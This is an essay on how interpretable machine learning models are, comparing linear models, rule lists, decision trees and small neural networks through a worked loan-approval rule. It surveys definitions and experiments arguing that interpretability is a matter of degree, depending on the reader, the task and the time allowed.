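# Degrees of interpretability: reading a machine learning model and understanding it

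## What it means to read a model and what it means to understand one

In machine learning, a model's interpretability is how well a particular person can understand it for a particular purpose. A bank's statistician may be able to follow a credit model that an applicant cannot, and the applicant may only want to know what would have changed the decision. Much of the literature nevertheless treats interpretability as a property that some kinds of model have and others lack, usually on the grounds that a person can read the first kind. But reading is only one of several abilities involved in understanding a model, and someone can follow every symbol of a short rule and still be wrong about what it does.

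A machine learning model is a procedure that turns inputs, such as facts about a loan applicant, into an output, such as a prediction or a decision. A programmer chooses the model's general form. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's numbers, called parameters, until its outputs agree reasonably well with those recorded in past cases. After training, anyone with access to the parameters can print them out, and the printout looks different depending on the model's form.

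### Four forms of model on the page

A linear model is a weighted sum. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, printed this one, in which each x stands for a measured input:

y = 2.1 + 3.8x₃ − 0.6x₈ + 83.2x₁₂ − 2.1x₁₇ + 3.2x₂₇

A person can get the output by multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the results. A positive weight means the output rises with that input. Logistic regression, a close relative, converts such a sum into a probability. Lenders have long relied on it. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. The inputs to these models include the average age of an applicant's accounts and the number of late payments.

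Rules look different. Suppose that a lender approves a loan if the applicant has an income and a credit history, or else has a guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the applicant does not) and collateral (an asset that the lender may seize). As a formula:

approve = (income AND credit history) OR (guarantor AND collateral)

A rule list expresses the same policy in an ordered series of if–then statements, and the first one that applies decides the case. If the applicant has income and credit history, approve; otherwise, if the applicant has a guarantor and collateral, approve; otherwise, refuse.

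A decision tree arranges the conditions as a sequence of tests. The reader starts at the top and follows the branch that matches each answer until an outcome appears:

```
Income?
├─ yes: Credit history?
│       ├─ yes: APPROVE
│       └─ no:  Guarantor?
│               ├─ yes: Collateral?
│               │       ├─ yes: APPROVE
│               │       └─ no:  REFUSE
│               └─ no:  REFUSE
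└─ no:  Guarantor?
        ├─ yes: Collateral?
        │       ├─ yes: APPROVE
        │       └─ no:  REFUSE
        └─ no:  REFUSE
```

This tree has 6 tests and 7 outcomes, though the formula has only four conditions. The tests for guarantor and collateral each appear twice because an applicant can fail the first half of the rule in two places, and the reader must try the second half from each. Pagallo calls this the replication problem in *Learning DNF by Decision Trees*. A rule made of ANDs joined by OR does not always have a concise tree, and the repetition can get much worse as the number of conditions grows.

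The tree also puts the tests in an order that the lender never chose. A tree that began with the guarantor would give each applicant the same answer as this one. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, argue that trees can mislead for this reason. If an applicant with a guarantor and collateral leaves the income box blank, a clerk working down the tree above is stuck at the first test, although the formula already settles the case. Such equivalent trees are common in practice. On records of 6,907 people, labelled by whether the police arrested them within two years of release from prison, McTavish and colleagues collected every tree that was nearly as good as the best one. They found about 12,785 trees on average, but only about 2,135 that differed in their predictions.

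A neural network also consists of weighted sums, stacked in layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function to the total (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, two units are enough for the loan rule:

h₁ = max(0, income + credit history − 1)

h₂ = max(0, guarantor + collateral − 1)

approve if h₁ + h₂ > 0

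Someone who builds this model by hand knows what h₁ stands for. Training instead produces thousands or billions of weights, such as 0.37 and −1.92, and intermediate quantities that nobody has named.

### How three of the forms came to be called interpretable

The usual argument for rule-based and additive models is that they resemble ordinary reasoning. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that rule-based models map closely onto familiar logical forms, while additive models let a person treat a decision as a total of separate effects. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) says that a reader can follow a decision tree's path from input to decision, and can see from a logistic regression how much each input adds to the log-odds (a rescaled probability) of the outcome. It says that multilayer neural networks are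 not usually considered interpretable, because the boundaries they draw between decisions are complex and the route to a decision is obscure.

Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and random forests, which combine the votes of perhaps a hundred trees, an F. He classed forests with neural networks as "complex black boxes". A black box is a device whose inputs and outputs one can observe but whose workings are hidden. The phrase fits a neural network rather oddly, since anyone who has the file can inspect every weight, even though they can't make sense of what they see.

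Breiman supported the A+ with a consulting story. He had grown a large tree to find out what delayed criminal trials in Colorado, and he presented it to the state's judges. One branch separated out "District N", where cases took longer. As he left, he heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in District N were dragging their feet. The judge had read a single test in the tree and found in it what he already believed. Breiman does not report whether the judge could have used the tree to work out the expected delay in a new case, or to say what would have shortened it. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) describes the interpretability of trees and rule lists as an "accepted belief" and questions it.

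### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, objected in 2016 that researchers were calling models interpretable without defining the term. He separated three things people might mean when they call a model transparent.

Simulatability concerns the model as a whole. A person should be able to step through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective. He also points out that a decision tree may be very large while any one path through it is short, so a person might be able to follow each prediction without being able to hold the whole tree in mind.

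A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. A test in a decision tree can stand for a plain description such as "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model can stand for the strength of an association. But Lipton warns that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity, so the explanation of one part can depend on which other parts are present. Breiman's equation, as printed, is not decomposable, because the reader can't tell what x₁₂ stands for.

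Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, training is provably guaranteed to reach a unique solution, even on new data. No comparable guarantee existed for deep neural networks when Lipton wrote. A person could know that training has this guarantee and still be unable to say anything about a particular decision.

Researchers still use Lipton's terms, but their meaning has changed. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, sort sixteen methods under Lipton's three headings. They use algorithmic transparency to mean that the mathematical steps from input to output can be inspected, which is a property of the finished model, whereas Lipton applied the term to training. They classify linear models as decomposable and trees as simulatable, limiting the trees to a depth of at most six tests to keep them so. They did not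 measure how interpretable the methods were to people, and they say that no accepted measure of interpretability exists.

Lipton contrasted all three kinds of transparency with post-hoc explanations, which are produced after training and need not describe how the model works. Such an explanation may highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, fit a small linear model to the large model's behaviour around one case, or point to similar past cases. In one system that Lipton discusses, one model chooses the moves in a game and a second, trained to reproduce human players' explanations, generates verbal reasons for them. The second model's explanations may therefore be plausible, meaning that readers are likely to accept them, but unfaithful, meaning that they have little to do with how the first model chose its moves.

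Billa and colleagues prefer models that are transparent by design because the explanation exactly represents the model's logic. This is true of the loan rule, since the formula is the model itself. But that does not establish how much a person knows after reading the formula.

### Five questions about one loan rule

A model is syntactically readable if a person can parse its symbols and structure and restate them. For example, the test labelled "Collateral?" checks whether the applicant has offered an asset that the lender may seize. Anyone who knows the word can tell this without looking at the rest of the tree. The same reader could restate the whole formula in English, as the lender's policy appeared above.

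Lipton's first kind of transparency requires that a reader be able to simulate the model, which means working out its output for a given input. For example, an applicant who lacks only credit history has income, a guarantor and collateral. In the formula, that gives (yes AND no) OR (yes AND yes), which reduces to no OR yes, so the lender approves. In the tree, the reader goes through four tests to reach the same result. The steps are easy, but a reader who skips them might guess wrong, because "lacks credit history" sounds like a reason for refusal.

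Removing income does not change the answer for this applicant. The first half of the rule had already failed because the applicant has no credit history, and the second half still holds. Yet the applicant's path through the tree begins with the income test, so a reader who took the path for a list of reasons would wrongly conclude that income had helped. For an applicant with income and credit history but no guarantor, removing income turns approval into refusal. Income matters only when the applicant has a credit history and lacks a guarantor, collateral or both, which covers three of the eight possible combinations of the other conditions. Predicting whether an output changes when an input does is called counterfactual simulation, and it requires the reader to calculate two outputs and compare them.

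A table of points could not save the reader this work. Suppose the lender gave each condition a fixed number of points and approved every total of at least t. Income and credit history together must reach t, and so must guarantor and collateral, so all four add up to at least 2t. But income and guarantor without the other two must fall short of t, and so must credit history and collateral, so the same four add up to less than 2t. This is a contradiction, so no such points exist. The worth of income depends on what else the applicant has, so it does not appear on the page as a single number.

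European law has come close to explicitly requiring this ability. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the resulting judgment, merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The court held that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A lender who sent a refused applicant the whole loan formula might therefore still not have explained the decision adequately.

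*Can anyone without collateral be approved?* Yes, anyone with income and a credit history can. To answer this, the reader has to reason about all possible applicants, not a particular one. Four yes-or-no conditions allow 16 kinds of applicant, of whom 8 have no collateral, and the lender approves 2 of those 8. A quicker method is to set collateral to "no" in the formula, which means the second half can never hold and leaves only "income AND credit history". One example is enough to establish a yes, but to establish a no, such as that nobody without both income and collateral gets a loan, the reader must rule out every case, by checking each or by an argument that covers them together. With 30 conditions there would be more than a billion cases. Validation means judging whether everything a rule permits meets a stated goal, so it depends on answers like these. A lender who wanted every loan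 backed by an asset has written the wrong rule, and could read it many times without noticing.

*What is the idea behind the rule?* Presumably, the lender wants one complete ground for expecting its money back, either the applicant's own earnings and record or another person's promise backed by an asset, and won't accept half of each. A loan officer who understands this could make a fair guess about a case the rule doesn't cover, such as an applicant with large savings. Donald Michie, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, reserved the highest of his levels of machine learning for systems whose results teach people something they can use in this way. If we replaced the four conditions with the letters A, B, C and D, we could still answer the questions about single applicants, changes and all possible cases, but we could no longer find the idea behind the rule.

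Someone who reads a trained model may not be able to guess the reason for a pattern in it. Lipton recounts a case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. A doctor could read that correctly and still draw a disastrous conclusion from it. The asthma patients in the data had done better because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive.

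There may also be several explanations and no reason to prefer one. Breiman printed his linear equation beside two others that fitted the same data about equally well. Each uses five inputs, and only x₈ appears in more than one equation. All three are easy to read, but, as Breiman complained, they differ on which variables are important.

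## Why a model's type and size do not settle whether people understand it

Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019) point out in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* that a rule-based model can grow until its users cannot comprehend it. Lipton went further and denied that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are "intrinsically interpretable". He suggested that a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

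The alternative is to treat interpretability as a matter of degree. The argument has three premises. First, people understand some models of a given type much better than others of the same type. Second, how well they understand a model depends on who they are, what they want to do with it and how long they have. Third, no principled cut-off separates interpretable models from the rest. If these premises are true, calling a model interpretable may be correct, but it leaves out who can understand it, how well, for what purpose and in how much time.

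Several standard definitions treat interpretability as a matter of degree and define it by what people can understand or predict. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) also refers to the degree to which humans can comprehend a model or decision. In the chapter *Interpretability* of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar quotes Miller and adds a definition based on prediction, "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result".

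Molnar credits that definition to Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*. Their own wording was closer to a yes-or-no test. As *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) quotes it, a method is interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". But a user may predict correctly seven times in ten or nineteen times in twenty, and may need ten seconds or an hour, so this test also allows for degrees. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) measures them with a score. People study examples of a model's behaviour together with explanations, then predict its output on new cases. The score is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had no explanations, so 80% against 64% would give 1.25.

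Definitions can't settle the matter, of course, since anyone may define a word as they like. The premises need support of their own.

### A small rule with an enormous tree

The loan rule from the previous section approved anyone who met both conditions in either of two pairs. Suppose the lender now accepts n different pairs. Writing a₁ and b₁ for the conditions in the first pair, a₂ and b₂ for those in the next, and so on, the formula is

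approve = (a₁ AND b₁) OR (a₂ AND b₂) OR … OR (aₙ AND bₙ)

The loan rule gains one term for each new pair, and the small neural network for it gains one unit. But a decision tree for the same rule with n pairs must have at least 2ⁿ leaves (the ends of its branches) where the outcome is refusal.

To see why, take the applicants who meet exactly one condition in every pair. There are 2ⁿ of them, because each of the n pairs allows two choices, and the lender refuses them all because none completes a pair. Suppose that a tree sends two of them, Ann and Bob, to the same leaf. They must differ in some pair. Say that Ann has an income but no credit history, and Bob has a credit history but no income. The path they share cannot include a test of income or credit history, because either test would have separated them.

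If Ann gains a credit history and nothing else about her changes, she still follows the same path, because nothing on it concerns credit history, and the tree still refuses her. But she now has both an income and a credit history, so the lender's rule approves her and the tree is wrong. A correct tree therefore puts each of these 2ⁿ applicants in a different leaf, so it has at least 2ⁿ leaves that refuse.

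The straightforward tree tests the pairs in turn. It uses two tests on the first pair and then, as before, needs two copies of the tree for the remaining pairs. Each new pair therefore doubles the number of tests and adds two, which gives 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 tests for n pairs.

| Pairs of conditions | Terms in the formula | Units in the network | Fewest refusing leaves in any tree | Tests in the straightforward tree |
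|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 32 | 62 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 2,046 |

The tree for ten pairs would fill 41 pages at fifty tests to a page, while the tree for two pairs took up a few lines. Both are decision trees made of plain yes-or-no questions, and no ordering of the tests could give the larger one fewer than 1,024 refusing leaves. A reader who saw only the 41 pages would struggle to discover that the lender was looking for one complete pair, but the network's ten units show this almost directly. A large tree can therefore be harder to understand than a compact network, as Lipton suggested, even when both give every applicant the same answer.

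However, the network is clear because someone built it that way, and a trained network that made the same decisions might be far less tidy. The proof is also about the length of a tree, not what people do with one. But it does show that decision trees range from ones a person can take in at a glance to ones nobody would read to the end.

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A tree of unlimited size can fit any finite data set perfectly, so it can match arbitrarily complicated functions. He argues that such functions are not interpretable, and neither are the trees that match them. He concludes that only small trees deserve their reputation for interpretability. He accepts a milder version of the point for linear models. Someone who knows how weighted sums work may still lose any overall grasp of one with a great many inputs.

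### One model, different readers and tasks

A clerk can work out the decision of the tree for ten pairs by hand much faster than the output of a linear model with 1,000 inputs. For one applicant, the clerk has to check at most 20 conditions in the tree, because no path tests any condition twice. For the linear model, the clerk has to multiply and add 1,000 times. At ten seconds a step, the tree would take at most about three minutes and the linear model nearly three hours.

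But suppose the clerk wants to know how the output changes if one input goes up by one. For the linear model, the clerk can just look up that input's weight. As Räz observes, the same change in an input of a linear model produces the same change in the output everywhere, so someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them. The clerk can't infer how a tree treats one group of applicants from how it treats another, and may have to go through up to 20 tests again. The tree is easier to understand for the first purpose and the linear model for the second, so neither has to be more interpretable overall.

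The time allowed also matters. The clerk could finish neither calculation in a minute but could finish both in a free afternoon. Lipton thought that, because human cognition is limited, what counts as a "reasonable" time might vary by only several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since three orders of magnitude separate one minute from almost 17 hours.

Whether people can understand a model also depends on the tools they may use, which the definition by Kim and colleagues leaves out. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* argues that if the user may predict a network's results with any tool, she can run an identical copy of the network, which makes every network perfectly interpretable. If she may use no tools at all, most of modern science fails the test too, because it depends on instruments. The paper accepts that the definition was clear enough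 for the image recognition it was meant for, where the user's only tool was her eyesight. For other tasks, one has to specify whether the user has a pencil, a calculator or a computer.

Whether people understand a model also depends on who is reading it. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) lists the observer and the observer's goal, along with the model's complexity, as factors that determine how well an interpretation works. It notes that an expert in the subject will have more intuition about it than an average person. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) say that a good interpretation should describe the model accurately and also be relevant, which they judge relative to a particular human audience.

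Some evidence suggests that whether readers find larger or smaller models more comprehensible depends on what they already know. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) describes a study in which Allahyari and Lavesson showed 100 students pairs of models and asked which were more comprehensible. The students favoured larger models for data about labour, a subject the researchers expected them to know well, and smaller models for data about contact lenses, which they were not expected to know much about. Allahyari and Lavesson suggested that extra steps and attributes may help a reader who knows the subject. Some other difference between the two sets of data could have caused this reversal, though, and the students' opinions about which models were comprehensible don't show whether they understood them.

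### Drawing a line

According to Räz, counting models above some level as interpretable would require a single scale on which every model has a place, and a good reason to put the line at one point on that scale rather than another.

He doubts that the scale exists. He considers only how well a person can grasp which outputs a model gives for which inputs, and leaves aside its training, its inner workings and its relation to the world. Even on this narrow question, he finds four things that matter. A model becomes harder to grasp as the number of possible inputs grows, as the model gets larger, and as the effect of a single input becomes less linear. It also becomes harder to grasp when the effect of one input depends on others, especially if it depends on many of them in complicated ways.

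One model can have simpler curves than another but more complicated interactions between its inputs. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve, which may bend in almost any way, and adds up the results, so no input alters the effect of another. Another method, multivariate adaptive regression splines, builds its model from straight pieces but lets inputs interact. Räz sees no neutral way to say which model is less interpretable.

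Räz concludes that interactions between inputs do not make a model hard to understand if they take a simple form, such as a short sequence of yes-or-no questions. In the original loan rule, all four inputs interact, yet the tree is short and easy to follow. Small trees like this one would be ruled out by a limit on interactions based on what a person can see in a graph, since a person can look at a graph of two inputs and an output but not at a graph of five variables.

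A size limit for one type of model doesn't require a universal scale, but it still has to be justified. Billa and colleagues counted trees as simulatable up to a depth of six tests. The straightforward tree for three pairs of loan conditions has six tests on its longest path, so it just meets that limit, while the tree for four pairs has eight and exceeds it. It would be surprising if readers could follow the first tree well but suddenly failed to follow the second. Räz takes this as a reason to treat interpretability as a matter of degree. A yes-or-no definition has to specify what counts as a "small" tree, which is unnecessary if we say only that trees become less interpretable as they grow.

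Defenders of cut-offs can reply that a cut-off may be useful even if its exact position is arbitrary, like an airline's 23-kilogram limit on suitcases. A hospital might similarly require that a nurse be able to work out a patient's risk score within 30 seconds and get it right 95 times in 100. This rule is sensible and a model could be tested against it, but it is based on the hospital's own nurses, their task and the time they have. A research group with a week to study the same model would set a different cut-off. Some writers object more fundamentally that interpretable models differ from others in kind, and the levels they propose need separate treatment.

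Models can still be compared without a universal line. A deep neural network usually has many inputs and parameters, responds nonlinearly to each input, and lets large numbers of inputs interact. It is at the difficult end of all four of Räz's dimensions, so he can assign it a low degree of interpretability without weighing one dimension against another. He also thinks the concept is meaningful without a single scale. He points out that mathematicians prove theorems by very different methods and can still check whether a given proof works.

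### Counting rules, weights and symbols

Since a model's type does not settle how well people understand it, researchers can measure its size instead, which a computer can do quickly and without volunteers. For rule-based models, they usually count the rules, the conditions in each rule or the conditions in the whole model. For a tree, they can count the tests or take its depth, which is the number of tests on the longest path. For a linear model, they count the non-zero coefficients, which are the weights that affect the output. Some training methods are designed to produce sparse linear models, in which most weights are zero. For a formula, they can count the symbols or measure the nesting depth, which is how many layers of brackets or definitions a reader must work through.

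Some researchers have used the number of rules or conditions in a model as if it measured comprehension. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Cano and colleagues designed a program in 2013 to maximise comprehensibility by minimising the number of rules and conditions. In 2015, Minnaert and colleagues studied the trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility, and measured comprehensibility by the number of rules.

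Learning algorithms favour short rules for a good reason that has nothing to do with readers. A program can fit its training data perfectly by writing a separate rule for every example, provided no two examples contradict each other, but such rules would be useless for new cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues accept this reason, but complain that the claim that people find shorter rules easier to understand has usually gone unchallenged.

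Model sizes are hard to compare across types because nobody has a way to convert between units such as tests and weights. The formula for the original loan rule contains four conditions, the tree contains six tests, and the network contains six weights and two constants.

Measures of size can also disagree within one type of model. Fürnkranz and colleagues give two lists of rules for recognising poisonous mushrooms, learned from the same 8,124 records. Most rules in the first list have a single condition, such as a foul smell, which picks out 2,160 poisonous mushrooms in the data and no edible ones. The second list has only seven rules, but most are much longer. Its first rule picks out 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones by combining five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The second list has fewer rules but more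 conditions in total, so which list is smaller depends on what one counts.

Nesting rules can make a model much smaller without clearly making it easier to understand. For example, a flat list needs 16 rules of five conditions each to express that an even number of five conditions are true. Fürnkranz and colleagues show that eight rules of two conditions are enough if some rules define intermediate results, such as whether an even number of the last two conditions are true, and other rules build on them. With 20 conditions, the flat list would need 524,288 rules and the nested version 38. But a reader of the nested version has to work through definitions that depend on other definitions, whereas each rule in the flat list refers directly to the inputs. Fürnkranz and colleagues think the nested version is much easier to comprehend, though they knew of no psychological research that established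 this. A reader who noticed that the rules only test whether the number of true conditions is even could count them without using either version.

A short description can also require a lot of work from the reader. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from Randall Munroe, in which a driver gets directions to take every left turn that does not lead onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. The directions fit in one sentence, but following them would require a good knowledge of arithmetic and American history.

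### Do people prefer shorter rules?

Fürnkranz and colleagues ran five experiments on the plausibility of rules, meaning how readily people accept them. They treated plausibility as separate from whether a person can apply a rule and whether the rule agrees with what the person already knows. They collected almost 3,000 judgments from 390 people recruited through an online platform in the United States, Britain and Canada.

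For their main test of length, the researchers used 158 pairs of rules produced by learning algorithms. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases. The rules predicted a film's rating, a city's quality of living, a country's rate of traffic accidents, or whether a mushroom was poisonous. The researchers chose these subjects so that participants would understand the rules but could not reliably tell whether they were true. In one pair, the shorter rule called a mushroom edible because of its smell alone, and the longer rule called it edible because of its broad gills, smooth stalk, single ring and brown spores.

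The participants read pairs of rules in plain English and rated which was more plausible on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. They had to pass a quiz to take part. Some questions showed the same rule twice with its conditions in a different order, and anyone who preferred one version got the question wrong. The researchers also removed people who finished a page in under three minutes.

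They then used Kendall's τ to measure how strongly differences in length were related to preferences. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if people tend to prefer longer rules, negative if they tend to prefer shorter ones, and 0 if there is no relation.

| Subject | Pairs | Judgments | τ, main test | τ, after a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | not reported |
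| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | not reported |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People showed no significant preference for shorter rules in any subject. For traffic and films, the results were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. For cities and mushrooms, people preferred the longer rules, and this was unlikely to be due to chance.

One possible cause of the preference for longer rules was that people had misread the word "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. A participant who read "and" this way would think that a rule with more conditions covered more cases, when each condition narrows it. So the researchers showed the same pairs to another group, whose quiz included rules with conditions that could not both be true. In this group the preference for longer rules disappeared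 for cities and shrank a little for mushrooms. The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Those who passed may have differed from the original group in other ways, since a harder quiz also excludes more careless readers. Still, the failures suggest that many people misread "and" even in a readable rule.

In another experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues found a different possible cause. They asked people how relevant various conditions seemed and compared the answers with the earlier preferences. People tended to prefer the rule containing the condition that seemed most relevant, and this generally mattered more than the average relevance of its conditions. A longer rule has more chances to include such a condition. For rules about films, the researchers also told some participants what percentage of the time each rule was right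 and how many cases it covered. Preferences correlated with the percentage (τ = 0.24) but not significantly with the number of cases, although a percentage based on 55 films is much less reliable than one based on 995.

A longer rule may also describe a category more fully than a shorter one. The rule *an animal with a trunk is an elephant* picks out elephants very well, but it would give someone who had never seen one very little idea of what to expect. A rule that added the size, grey skin, tusks and big ears would pick out the same animals and describe them more fully. Fürnkranz and colleagues trace this distinction to Michalski, who in 1983 contrasted rules that separate a category from others with rules that describe what its members have in common. They also cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The experts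 preferred a display that gave weights for all the attributes and sorted them into those for and against the conclusion.

None of these experiments shows that people understand longer rules better. The online participants never had to classify a mushroom, so a person who found the longer rule more convincing might still have misapplied it. When researchers have measured how people use models, people have tended to answer more slowly or less accurately with larger ones, as Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011. The rules were also short, most with no more than a handful of conditions, and participants saw them two at a time, which is very different from reading a model with hundreds of rules. The strongest result rests on only ten pairs. The experiments do undermine the practice of shortening a model and reporting the reduction as a gain in interpretability, which assumes that everything that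 makes people accept or understand a model improves as the model gets shorter.

Software engineers have had similar trouble with program code, despite having many automatic measures of its readability and complexity. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019), Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues collected 444 evaluations from 63 developers, who read pieces of code and answered questions that tested their understanding. They compared the results with 121 measures of the code, its documentation and the developers. None of the measures, including those designed for readability and complexity, captured how well the developers understood the code. Combining several measures helped somewhat, but the predictions were still not good enough for practical use.

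## Proposed levels of interpretability and their criteria

Comparing the interpretability of two models requires a criterion. The number of rules or tests in a model is an inadequate criterion if it doesn't track what people understand. Researchers have proposed several sets of levels or aspects of interpretability, each with its own criteria. Some of these sets use the same word for different things, and a model can do very well on one scale and badly on another.

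### What the system has to produce

In 1988, Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also puts what it has learned into symbolic form, such as rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who studied only the data.

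Suppose a program learns the lender's policy from past decisions. If it predicts new decisions better after 1,000 cases than after 100, it meets the weak criterion. If it prints the formula with its two pairs of conditions, it meets the strong one. To test it against the ultra-strong criterion, a researcher could give some trainee loan officers the past decisions and others the formula, then ask both groups about new applicants. The program would meet the criterion only if the trainees with the formula answered more of these cases correctly.

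The weak criterion does not involve readers, and a deep neural network can easily meet it. The strong criterion concerns only the form of the result, so the 41-page tree for ten pairs of conditions would qualify even if nobody finished reading it. Only the ultra-strong criterion depends on how people perform, and it is hard to meet. If the trainees could have worked out the formula from the past decisions, showing it to them would not help and the program would fail. Symbolic results can even do harm. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) reports that some machine-learned theories of simple two-player games left people performing significantly worse than people who learned unaided.

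Derek Doran, Sarah Schulz and Tarek Besold proposed different levels in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017). They call a system opaque if its users cannot see how it gets from input to output, as when a company keeps its program secret. In an interpretable system, users can see, study and understand the mathematical steps. A comprehensible system produces symbols, usually words or pictures, along with its output to help users work out for themselves how the input led to the output. For example, a loan program might return the words "no collateral" with a refusal.

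The loan program could do this while its calculations stayed hidden, so a system can be comprehensible in this sense without being interpretable. Doran and colleagues treat the two properties as separate improvements on opacity. They think neither is enough, because users still have to supply the reasoning that connects the symbols to the decision, and different users may reason differently. They reserve the term "truly explainable" for systems that do this reasoning themselves.

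### What a reader has to do with the model

Fürnkranz and colleagues start from the reader. They distinguish three aspects of interpretability. The syntactic aspect is whether a user can grasp the knowledge that the model encodes, the epistemic aspect is whether that knowledge agrees with what people already know about the subject, and the pragmatic aspect is whether the model serves its intended purpose. They then define a comparison for each:

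- A model is more *comprehensible* than another, for a given task, if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases drawn at random.
- It is more *justifiable* if it violates fewer of the constraints that the user's prior knowledge imposes.
- It is more *plausible* if the user is more likely to accept it, in the dictionary sense of agreeing that it is satisfactory or right.

The grouping largely follows one that Bibal and Frénay published in 2016, but they used "interpretability" only for the syntactic group and treated justifiability and acceptability as related but different concepts. If a doctor can follow a model but rejects it because it contradicts medical knowledge, Bibal and Frénay would call the model interpretable but unjustifiable, while Fürnkranz and colleagues would say that it lacks one aspect of interpretability.

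Comprehensibility requires applying the model correctly as well as parsing and restating its symbols, so the word "syntactic" is misleading here. Someone who can read a rule aloud and explain each term, but who takes "and" to mean "or", has syntactic readability and would still do badly on this measure. A claim that a model is "syntactically interpretable" may therefore be stronger than it sounds. The definition also doesn't specify how long people may study the model or whether they may look at it while they answer, and either could change how many mistakes they make.

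Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate the three aspects with models of the weather. One model predicts that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone with a calendar can apply this rule, so it is highly interpretable in the syntactic sense. It has little epistemic interpretability, because people know that the weather does not depend on whether the date is odd.

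A reader may correctly give the model's forecast for all 365 days of a year and still miss one of its consequences. The 31st of a month and the 1st of the next are both odd, so the model predicts two rises in a row at the end of every 31-day month. An ordinary year has 186 odd dates and 179 even ones, so if every rise and fall were the same size, each year would end warmer than it began.

Another model predicts that tomorrow's temperature will be about the same as today's. It is easy to apply and agrees with experience, but Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that people may not accept it as an explanation of a forecast. That surely depends on what they want it for. It may be enough for someone deciding whether to take a coat, but a meteorologist would learn nothing from it about why the weather changes.

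Fürnkranz and colleagues describe the pragmatic aspect in terms of purpose but define plausibility in terms of acceptance. These can differ, because people may accept a model that serves their purpose badly. In one passage they even class plausibility as epistemic rather than pragmatic, though they admit that the boundaries are soft.

Plausibility captures something that the other definitions miss. Fürnkranz and colleagues compare two learned rules about cities. One predicts a high quality of living in any city that has hosted the Summer Olympics. The other predicts it in any city where at least one record was made and which has at least 22 companies or organisations. People can apply both rules, and neither contradicts what they know, but participants in an earlier experiment rated the Olympic rule highly and the other poorly.

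Comprehensibility alone would also favour some useless models. For example, anyone could correctly apply a model that approved every loan. Fürnkranz and colleagues make this point about any model that gives every case the same answer, and say that such a model would hardly be justifiable.

### Two meanings of δ-interpretability

Some definitions express interpretability as a number. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Dhurandhar and colleagues call a model δ-interpretable relative to a target, typically a person, if information from the model can improve the target's performance by a factor of δ. For example, if a loan officer gets 60% of cases right alone and 72% after studying a model, δ is 1.2.

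This resembles ultra-strong learning, but the model does not have to produce rules. The information might be a list of ten past applicants who were hard for the model to classify, and the officer might improve by studying them without reading any part of the model. The target does not have to be a person either. If information from a large neural network makes a small decision tree more accurate, the network is δ-interpretable relative to the tree, even though no person has understood anything.

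Improvement is also different from being able to predict the model. A loan officer who could predict every decision of a very inaccurate model would understand it well in one sense, but might be no better at lending money.

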